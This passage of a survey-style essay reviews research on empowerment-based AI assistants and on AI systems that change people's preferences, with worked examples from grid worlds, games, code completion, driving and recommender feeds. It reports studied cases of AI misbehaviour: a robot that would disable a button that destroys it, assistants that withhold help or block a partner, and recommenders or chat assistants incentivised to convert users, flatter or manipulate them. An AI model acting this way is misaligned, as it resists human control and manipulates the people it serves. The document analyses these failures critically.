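where c sets how much the person's options count. The usual alternative is to infer a person's goal and help them reach it, which can go badly if the guess is wrong. To compare the two, the researchers simulated a person trapped by heavy blocks on a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. It estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states.

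The table shows the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in the successful trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
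| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Increases empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

The goal-inferring assistant failed when it put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so nothing changed. The empowerment assistant never got stuck like this, but it was slower because it opened routes the person didn't need.

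Du and colleagues then had 20 people play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's commands but couldn't see the flags. Computing empowerment takes too long during a game, so the researchers instead simulated ten random flights from the lander's current position and measured how widely the end points were spread.

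Each person played 50 games with a copilot that had this bonus and 50 with one that didn't. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 out of 7). They rated it higher for leaving them in control (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest this was partly because the copilot steadied the lander but also took away some of their sideways control.

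The substitute doesn't distinguish control from chance. A gust of wind that threw the lander about would also spread out the end points, even though the player would have less control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes similar noise everywhere. Where that assumption fails, an assistant could score well by moving people into unpredictable situations.

### Estimating empowerment in larger settings

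Counting end states becomes impractical when there are many of them. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead have the assistant learn from experience how much a person's action reveals about what happens later. For each action and later state, the reward is

log₂ [P(later state | present state, person's action) ÷ P(later state | present state)]

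If a driver uses four manoeuvres equally often and each leads to a different place, knowing the manoeuvre raises the probability of the place the driver reaches from ¼ to 1, which gives 2 bits. The researchers train two neural networks to distinguish the state that followed a given moment from states that followed other moments. Only one receives the person's action as input, and the difference between their scores estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities with and without the action.

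This measures *effective empowerment*, which depends on what the person actually does. If the driver brakes 97% of the time and uses each of the other three manoeuvres 1% of the time, effective empowerment is about 0.24 bits, although the driver still has 2 bits by the original definition. Using this measure helps the assistant concentrate on choices people really make, but it also leads the assistant to put little value on an escape route that a driver hardly ever needs.

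Myers and colleagues tested their assistant on *Overcooked*, the cooking game that Hong and colleagues used to study influence. Its partner was a program trained to imitate human players. In three kitchens, the assistant scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3, compared with 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3 for an assistant that moved at random. The method from *AvE* did worse than random in all three kitchens, and a method that inferred the partner's objective did worse than random in two.

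In one kitchen, the assistant waited until its partner put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. It followed its partner's lead, whereas Hong and colleagues' program blocked its partner's way to the onions. Myers and colleagues didn't test their assistant with real people, who might react differently.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, a person with high effective empowerment must do reasonably well by their own objective on average. The proof uses a long time horizon and assumes that every state can eventually be reached and that people's objectives are spread evenly over all states. Drivers don't meet the last condition, because almost all of them want to avoid certain states, such as being in a ditch.

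### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write a long block that goes wrong partway through because it assumes something the programmer didn't intend. Ellis and colleagues wanted theirs to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer next had a real choice to make.

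They train it on finished programs, with no ratings from users:

1. Cut a program off at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate how probable each successive piece of the real continuation is.
3. Multiply these probabilities together until the product falls below a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest the continuation up to that point and then stop.

For example, with a threshold of 0.8 and pieces whose probabilities are 0.95, 0.97, 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.83 after three pieces and 0.33 after four, so the assistant learns to suggest three. This relates to empowerment because a predictable action carries little information about the future, so a programmer gives up little by leaving it to the assistant. However, the probability gives only a rough upper limit on that information, and the programmer may still want to change a predictable line.

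In a study, 18 people each worked on a programming problem for 15 minutes with this assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained version of the same model, whose suggestions the researchers had capped at a fixed length. Of the 18, 78% said they would rather use the empowerment assistant (p = 0.015). They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. The empowerment assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other, and its suggestions were about half as long.

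People may have liked the assistant only because its suggestions were shorter and less frequent. In tests with a simulated programmer, the researchers' method produced more correct programs than assistants trained to give short suggestions of fixed or random length. But the human study used a much looser threshold, which the researchers chose because people in a pilot preferred it. So the human study is stronger evidence that people liked the assistant than that empowerment was the reason.

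### Options that people don't want

Having more options isn't always better. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who can travel to fewer places on holiday after having a child. An assistant that maximised their options might try to stop them from having the child. Counting options can also miss harm. Someone who leaves a chat with a false belief, as some users in the study by Sharma and colleagues apparently did, may still have all the options they had before.

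Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, answer part of this objection by counting goals instead of states. Their measure of a person's power is

log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (chance of attaining the goal)²

The chance is lower for goals that take longer to reach. A person who is certain to reach whichever of k goals they choose still has log₂ k bits, but squaring the chances gives more weight to goals that people can reach reliably. Two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

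The chances also depend on how people actually behave, including their mistakes. A robot with this objective would therefore avoid very long menus, because people choose worse from them. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, and it would commit in advance to how it will respond, so that people can plan around it. Sagheb and colleagues' car, by contrast, kept its influence by leaving drivers unsure what it would do.

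These results come from theory and small worked cases, not experiments. Protecting people's options also doesn't remove the robot's incentive to manipulate them. It might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them to coordinate. In most of the cases Heitzig and Potham analysed, the robot would also disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed.

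Their measure still counts every possible goal equally, so it would give the couple's wish for a child no extra weight. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting goals by what the robot learns about a person, and Du and colleagues propose combining empowerment with goal inference. Both would reintroduce some of the guessing about people's goals that empowerment was meant to avoid.

### Help withheld to keep options open

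A lander can reach many places while it is in the air but almost none once it has landed, so when Du and colleagues set c too high, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing. Any assistant that values keeping a person's options open has some reason to delay actions that reduce them, such as sending a letter or signing a contract.

Heitzig and Potham reply that their robot would obey eventually, because a person whose commands never take effect can't attain the goals behind them. In one worked example, the person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and the robot asks for a single confirmation before acting. The robot behaves this way only if it treats the outcome as a goal the person might have. The bonus for the lander's copilot included no such goal, and only the ordinary reward for landing led it to land.

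The coding assistant withholds help in a milder way, by stopping early. This does little harm to the programmer, who can keep typing. It would do more harm to someone who can't do the next step alone, and the method has no way to detect that.

### One person's options at another's expense

The assistant served one person in all these experiments. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. On a grid of 25 squares, the assistant moved boxes to help a user while the bystander tried to reach its own goals. The researchers compared the bystander's effective empowerment under the trained assistant and under one that acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 random layouts, and each figure is the share in which the bystander was worse off with the trained assistant.

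| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some of the losses came from the assistant getting in the bystander's way. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stopped on the goal itself. Other losses came from neglect, as when an assistant left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it did nothing for the user. An assistant acting at random would sometimes free the bystander by accident, so leaving it trapped counts as a loss relative to the random baseline.

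To explain the 27%, Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment assistant seldom used its power to freeze because its calculations assumed that the bystander moved at random, and so already allowed for the bystander's movements. The goal-inferring assistant apparently treated those movements as interference and stopped them. The empowerment assistant protected the bystander better only because of this modelling shortcut, since neither assistant's objective gave any weight to the bystander's options.

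One remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Researchers haven't agreed on how to weight the bystander's empowerment against the user's, and an assistant may know little about what a bystander can do.

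Heitzig and Potham choose a rule that favours whoever has least. At one setting, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one can justify taking the other's last bit. They admit this may seem extreme, and defend it by comparing it to minimal individual rights.

### Knowing what people are able to do

Empowerment requires a model of what people can do, though not of what they want. In the grid experiment, Du and colleagues assumed that the person could step onto any free neighbouring square. If a car's model assumes that every driver can brake as hard as the best driver, it will include manoeuvres that a tired driver in an old van can't perform. The car may then take away that driver's last real option while its model still includes several.

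This is another case of model exploitation, because the planner will tend to choose plans for which the model overestimates people's options. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in the model of people's behaviour could amount to "wishful thinking". But a car's physical limits are easier to measure than a driver's intentions, and a designer can assume less ability than most people have.

### Two drivers and one gap

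No published planner for road cars appears to reward the empowerment of other drivers. Some planners compute options, but only for the car they control. *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (2023), for example, describes a planner that works out where its car can go without entering space that others occupy.

The closest system is an indoor-style crowd robot from researchers at BMW and the University of Amsterdam. In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020) rewarded the robot for reaching its goal safely and for the empowerment of the people around it. Among five simulated pedestrians, the robot took 10.9 seconds to arrive and the pedestrians took 9.1. A leading rival without the empowerment reward took 10.6 seconds, but the pedestrians then needed 10.7, because the rival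 had learned that people would get out of its way. The pedestrians also took 9.1 seconds when they couldn't see the robot and so never reacted to it, so by that measure the empowerment robot didn't delay them. The simulated pedestrians all followed the same collision-avoidance formula, but 30 people who each steered a pedestrian in a simulator also rated the robot as more social than its rivals.

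*In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) proposed human empowerment as a way to judge how robots move among people. Researchers in Delft have a simpler measure, *feasible action-space reduction*, which is the share of someone's available actions that another road user removes, compared with a default move. A car that cuts a driver's available manoeuvres from four to one scores ¾. The measure is meant to assign responsibility, and *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends it to groups. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) suggests that it could also guide a machine's decisions.

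In the earlier merge example, the car's penalty is 4 for waiting and 0 for cutting in. If cutting in reduces the driver's safe manoeuvres from four to one, the driver loses 2 bits, so the car waits if its penalty for each lost bit is more than 2. Unlike the courtesy term, the penalty for lost bits also applies when a car blocks one of two lanes that a driver likes equally, because the driver loses one bit despite being hardly inconvenienced.

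Empowerment by the original definition doesn't depend on how readily a driver gives way, but under effective empowerment, a driver who always brakes has 0 bits to begin with, so the car could box that driver in without any penalty. With either version, a very large penalty per bit lost would make the car hang back in dense traffic like the hovering lander, because joining a full lane nearly always takes some manoeuvres away from the driver behind.

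Suppose two drivers, one on each side of an automated car's lane, both want to move into it. The car can slow to open a gap for one of them, but not both. Without the gap, driver A has two safe manoeuvres and driver B has one.

| Who gets the gap | Driver A | Driver B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 manoeuvres, 1.58 bits | 1 manoeuvre, 0 bits | 1.58 bits |
| B | 2 manoeuvres, 1 bit | 2 manoeuvres, 1 bit | 2 bits |

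The car makes room for B. Even a plain total of bits favours the driver with fewer options, because going from one manoeuvre to two adds more than going from two to three. Heitzig and Potham's rule would lead to the same choice.

But the car makes room for B even if A is about to miss an exit and B only wants to pass a lorry, because the calculation doesn't include either driver's reasons. If both start with the same number of manoeuvres, the totals are equal and the measure can't be used to choose between them. The car would then need a traffic rule, such as who has priority, or a guess at what each driver wants.

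## Steering an action and changing a preference compared

When a car infers whether a driver needs to reach an exit or only wants to pass a lorry, the inference can be right or wrong, because the driver's reasons don't depend on what the car does. A recommender that infers what a user wants may also be changing what they want. This is the main reason to think that changing a preference differs in kind from steering an action. There are also reasons to think that the difference is one of degree, and that it has little to do with whether an influence is wrong.

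### The driver's standards survive the merge

In the merge example, the driver's penalty is 3 for braking and 0 for an undisturbed drive. Those figures are the same before the car cuts in, while the driver brakes, and a week later. The driver can use them to judge the car, and a designer can put them into a courtesy term. If the driver later changes their mind about the merge, it is probably because they learned something, such as that the car was taking someone to hospital.

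In the gardening example, the user would have rejected the politics feed at first but would choose it after seeing it for a few days, and would not be mistaken about any fact either time.

In a talk, *The Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have already taken it, and they tell you it is wonderful. They may be sincere, but they are judging as vampires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and also changes their core preferences. Her main real-life example is becoming a parent. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't simply pick the option that suits their preferences, because having the child will change those preferences.

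A growing interest in politics is a much smaller change, and most gardeners can imagine it well enough, so it raises only the second half of Paul's problem, whether the old or the new preferences should decide.

### Rewards that the system can change

A planning problem usually has a reward function R(s, a), which scores action a in situation s by the same standards throughout. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions:

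R(s, a; θ)

Here θ is the person's cognitive state, and each θ comes with its own scores. The rule for what happens next covers the person as well as the world:

(s, θ) and action a → next (s, θ)

An action can therefore change the standards that will score later actions. The paper calls this a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*.

In its main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories each day or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and a day without them turns him back. Bob's two sets of standards are:

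| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Over three days, original Bob would score doing nothing at 30 and daily conspiracy theories at −300, while converted Bob would score doing nothing at −300 and daily conspiracy theories at 300. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no plan is best by every set of standards the person could come to have.

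An ordinary planning problem is the special case in which θ never changes, so some plan is always at least as good as every other by the person's standards. A single merge fits this case if it doesn't change the driver's preferences. The car may act against the driver's interests, but those interests are well defined. This is the most exact version of the claim that steering an action differs from changing a preference.

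This distinction only roughly separates actions from preferences, because θ also covers beliefs and emotions. A driver who is frightened by a merge may therefore have a new θ too. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change of reward, but current methods for learning rewards from people's choices and ratings can't reliably separate the two.

### Eight objectives for a person who changes

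To plan for Bob, a designer has to decide whose standards count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| Objective | Standards that score each day | Bob, starting unconverted | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has that day | Converted | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Converted | Gives his earlier wishes no weight |
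| Initial reward | Those he had at the start | Left alone | Holds him to his first wishes, and can still change him |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | Left alone | Can't help him improve on them, and can still change him |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has that day, but no plan may alter how they develop | Left alone | Often allows nothing except inaction |
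| Myopic reward | Those he has now, for the next step only | Left alone | Misses later costs, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and none may do worse than without the system | Left alone | Often allows nothing except inaction |

*Real-time reward* resembles the objective of a recommender trained for long-term engagement. Over three days, converting Bob scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. Over two days it scores 0, compared with 20, so the system has an incentive to convert him only if it counts the third day. The researchers also prove that, in simple cases with two sets of standards and an irreversible change between them, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the person's average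 reward is higher afterward.

*Final reward* is worse because conversion scores 300 over three days and still scores highest when there is only one day. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual training of chat assistants, which can reward flattery because people judge an answer after reading it.

*Initial reward* scores everything by the old standards, but this doesn't remove the problem. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and convert him again if he recovers. It can also push people away from the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. Once he is a poet, he will hate it. A system that serves his original ambition encourages him to start and then to carry on, even though each day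 scores −10 by his new standards.

*Natural shifts reward* gives the same wrong result for Derek. It uses the standards he would have had without the system, and those also favour poetry because he would have kept his ambition.

*Myopic reward*, which counts only the immediate result, fails when the harm comes later. Clickbait gets a click today but makes users distrust the feed, and a system with myopic reward will still choose it. According to the paper, YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but longer horizons also give a system more reward for slowly changing users' tastes.

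Under the two cautious objectives, the system converts neither Bob nor Derek, but in most of the paper's examples it does nothing at all. ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficient and "unambiguously desirable", permits influence as long as every version of the person does at least as well, by their own standards, as they would without the system. Where only inaction qualifies, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system.

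Even ParetoUD can lead a system to do something doubtful. In one example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. Under ParetoUD, the system makes him anxious about dehydration to persuade him that he needs three. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess and admit that the example is rather implausible.

### Bob and Diana

That leaves *privileged reward*, which works if the designer picks the right standards, but the formulas don't specify which those are. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100, but when energised, she scores it at 100 and wants to be nudged even when she is tired. All the numbers and effects are the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob.

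Any objective that uses only those numbers must treat the two cases alike. A designer could say that Diana judges her own life better after being energised and that Bob judges his worse after being converted, but that opinion comes from outside the model. It is also disputable, because Diana may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone.

One reply is that the numbers are incomplete, and a fuller account of what Bob and Diana care about would distinguish their cases. Carroll and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information. Real-time reward also adds original Bob's −100 to converted Bob's 100, as if the two used the same scale. Either Bob could exaggerate his score to get his way if he knew how the designer would use it.

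The examples are invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it, and an AI system might likewise behave acceptably without a definition of the best behaviour.

### Preferences that grow out of actions

People often come to like what they do, which is one reason to think that steering an action and changing a preference differ only in degree. Carroll and colleagues include a version of the cooking game *Overcooked* in which this happens. Besides the team's score, the player gets a reward of θ for each onion they deliver and 1 − θ for each plate. Every onion moves θ halfway to 1, and every plate moves it halfway to 0.

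A player who begins with θ at 0 cares only about plates. Suppose a robot stands in front of the plates, so the player delivers onions to keep the score up. θ rises to ½ after one onion, ¾ after two, and ⅞ after three. The robot has only steered three actions, much as Hong and colleagues' program did when it stood between its partner and the onions, but the player now prefers onions. A soup takes three onions and one plate, so a player who likes onions can collect more reward. Real-time reward therefore favors blocking the plates, while initial reward favors stopping the player from ever trying an onion.

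The halving rule is an assumption, but Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, cite psychological evidence for the general idea. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure. In a 2012 experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, people stated their views, the experimenters secretly altered the answers, and participants often changed their views to match. Ashton and Franklin complain that designers accept changes in behaviour as normal without acknowledging the changes in preference that follow. Franklin and colleagues call the change in preference an externality of the change in behaviour, like pollution from a factory. Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, consider the risk of preference change high for robots that adapt to a user, because they think robots can influence behaviour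 in ways that other everyday technology can't.

If this is right, a system that learns preferences from behaviour can cause its own wrong inferences to become true. A robot that blocks the plates and then records onion deliveries would wrongly infer that the player likes onions, but after a few more deliveries the player would like them. Ashton and Franklin conclude that it becomes impossible to know whether a system serves its users well or has changed them so that its service suits them.

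Steering an action can gradually lead to changing a preference, but the driving experiments suggest how the two differ. Drivers who met the same pushy car many times learned to resist it, and they had a reason to because they still minded the delay. A driver who had stopped caring about delays would have had no such reason. The experimenters didn't test whether any drivers had begun to care less about delays, and a few dozen encounters may be too few for that to happen.

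The argument does establish that designers can't protect people's preferences just by limiting themselves to steering actions. A person can also agree to each step without agreeing to the result. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of love, a smile, a coffee and a dinner change nobody's life, but decades later the couple want things they couldn't have imagined wanting. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommends small steps for big decisions, such as living together before marrying, because a person can still turn back. That works only if the person can see where the steps are leading, and few people using a feed can see that.

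### Welcome changes and coerced actions

Even if changing people's preferences differs sharply in kind from steering their actions, that wouldn't show that it is worse. People pay for courses in music or wine partly to acquire tastes they don't yet have. The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that it is rational to begin such a course with only a vague idea of what one hopes to appreciate. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the whole point of a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot.

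Coercing a driver into braking doesn't change the driver's preferences, but it is more dangerous than giving someone a new interest in politics. Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper on manipulation uses the same words, such as persuasion, nudging, manipulation and coercion, for changes in people's behaviour and in their mental states.

The wrong may instead lie in who makes the choice. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) raises the question of whether it is wrong to cause someone else to have a transformative experience. Farbod Akhlaghi, a philosopher whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defends a duty not to interfere when people choose such experiences to find out who they will become. On this view, the driver who is forced to brake and the user whose tastes a feed secretly cultivates have a similar complaint, because someone else made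 a choice that was theirs to make. An adult who signed up for a wine course has no such complaint, because they chose the course themselves.

Children are a harder case, because parents and schools have to choose for them. The encyclopedia discusses parents who decide whether a deaf child should have a cochlear implant, usually before the age of three. Either way, the child may grow up unable to say that the other life would have been better, since each life brings its own standards and community. Parents may thus shape the values by which their child later judges the decision, without doing a wrong that anyone can identify.

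The difference between actions and preferences still matters for judging whether an influence was good. Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised nudging, hold that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". The driver who braked can apply that test, but the answer from the user of the politics feed depends on whether they are asked before or after the feed changed their preferences.

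### Dividing the decision among a person's selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects to Thaler and Sunstein's test for this reason and proposes a replacement. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book about which values should guide a decision that will change them, he treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves. Each self scores the options, each score gets a weight, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted total. If nobody knows how the person will change, the calculation can include several possible future selves according to their probability.

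Ten days of the politics feed score 70 when judged by the user's tastes as they develop and 40 when judged by their first-day tastes. Ten days of gardening score 50 either way. If the developing tastes have weight w and the first-day tastes have the rest, politics scores 40 + 30w, so it wins when w is above ⅓. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 work on recommenders gives the same calculation when its penalty on preference shifts uses the user's initial preferences as the baseline. Their λ is the weight on the first-day tastes, so gardening wins when λ is above ⅔. A designer who sets the strength of that penalty is choosing how much weight each set of tastes gets, whether or not they think of it that way.

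According to the encyclopedia, Paul objects that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people, and that it assumes their scores are comparable. The second objection also applies to real-time reward, and to any courteous car that weighs its own delay against another driver's discomfort. Pettigrew suggests a way to align the scales, but philosophers still dispute whether any such comparison succeeds.

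Unlike separate people, a person's earlier and later selves don't exist at the same time. A driver can sound the horn at another driver, but once a feed has changed someone's tastes, their earlier self is no longer there to object. Also, a person who uses Pettigrew's method to decide about adoption sets the weights for their own life, but a company that used it for a feed would set them for its users, and might make money from their new tastes.

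### Duration, reversibility and notice

| Influence | How long it lasts | What undoes it | What the person notices | Shared rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car makes a driver brake once | Seconds, unless they crash | Speeding up again | The car, but perhaps not that it relied on the braking | Right of way |
| A car makes the same driver brake every day | Until the driver learns to expect something else | Different experience on the road | Each merge, but perhaps not the new habit | Right of way for each merge, none for the habit |
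| A feed changes what a user likes | Unknown | Other posts, if the user still wants them | The posts, but perhaps not their effect | None about which tastes to encourage |
| A course changes what a student likes | Often for years | Other experiences | Usually that this is the aim | Enrolment, or a public curriculum |

Steering an action can't be distinguished from changing a preference by duration alone. A misjudged merge can cause a crash that does permanent harm, while most of the effect of persuasive AI conversations on people's attitudes had gone when researchers checked five to ten months later. A short-lived change in preference may matter less than a momentary mistake on a motorway.

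Calling a change reversible can mean that it is easy to undo or that the person will want to undo it. A changed preference may be reversible only in the first sense, because the wish to go back may disappear along with the old preference. Bob's conversion wears off after a single day without conspiracy theories, but converted Bob scores that day at −100 and would ask the system not to stop. Similarly, three plates would bring the onion player's θ down from ⅞ to about 0.11, but someone who now prefers onions has little reason to deliver them. A driver who has just braked, by contrast, wants to speed up again, so the effect ends without anybody's help. Setting an end date for a preference change in advance would help, though the later self might resent it as much as tired Diana resents her trainer.

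A person can also miss a change in their own preferences even if they notice everything the system does, whereas a driver will almost certainly notice that they are braking. In the 2012 experiment that Ashton and Franklin describe, people mistook altered answers for their own.

### What right of way permits

Drivers with priority routinely make others wait, and hardly anyone calls it manipulation, because a public rule has already settled who waits. The rule binds every driver, and those who give way at one junction have priority at the next. A planner that counts on a driver to stop at a give-way line relies on a rule that driver has already accepted. The Berkeley car that cut in relied on more than an accepted rule, because in most places a driver already in a lane has priority over one moving into it. Custom allows some exceptions, since drivers in slow traffic often let others in and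 a turn signal works as a request.

The licence covers who goes first, but not every method of making that happen. Having priority didn't entitle the car in the Delft experiment to mislead the waiting drivers about how much time they had. The licence also ends with the encounter. No traffic rule lets a fleet make a city's drivers more timid over several years, even if each car keeps to its right of way at every junction.

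Feeds have no rule comparable to right of way, which works without anyone knowing what either driver wants. Users agree to terms of service and choose whom to follow, but neither settles which of their tastes a company may cultivate. The draft EU AI Act of 2023 dealt with manipulation of behaviour, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* argues that this could let a system change people's preferences as long as their behaviour didn't change straight away. The paper proposes banning systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort preferences. To enforce a ban on distortion, a regulator would have to say what someone's undistorted preferences would have been, which again raises the problem of choosing among Bob's possible selves.
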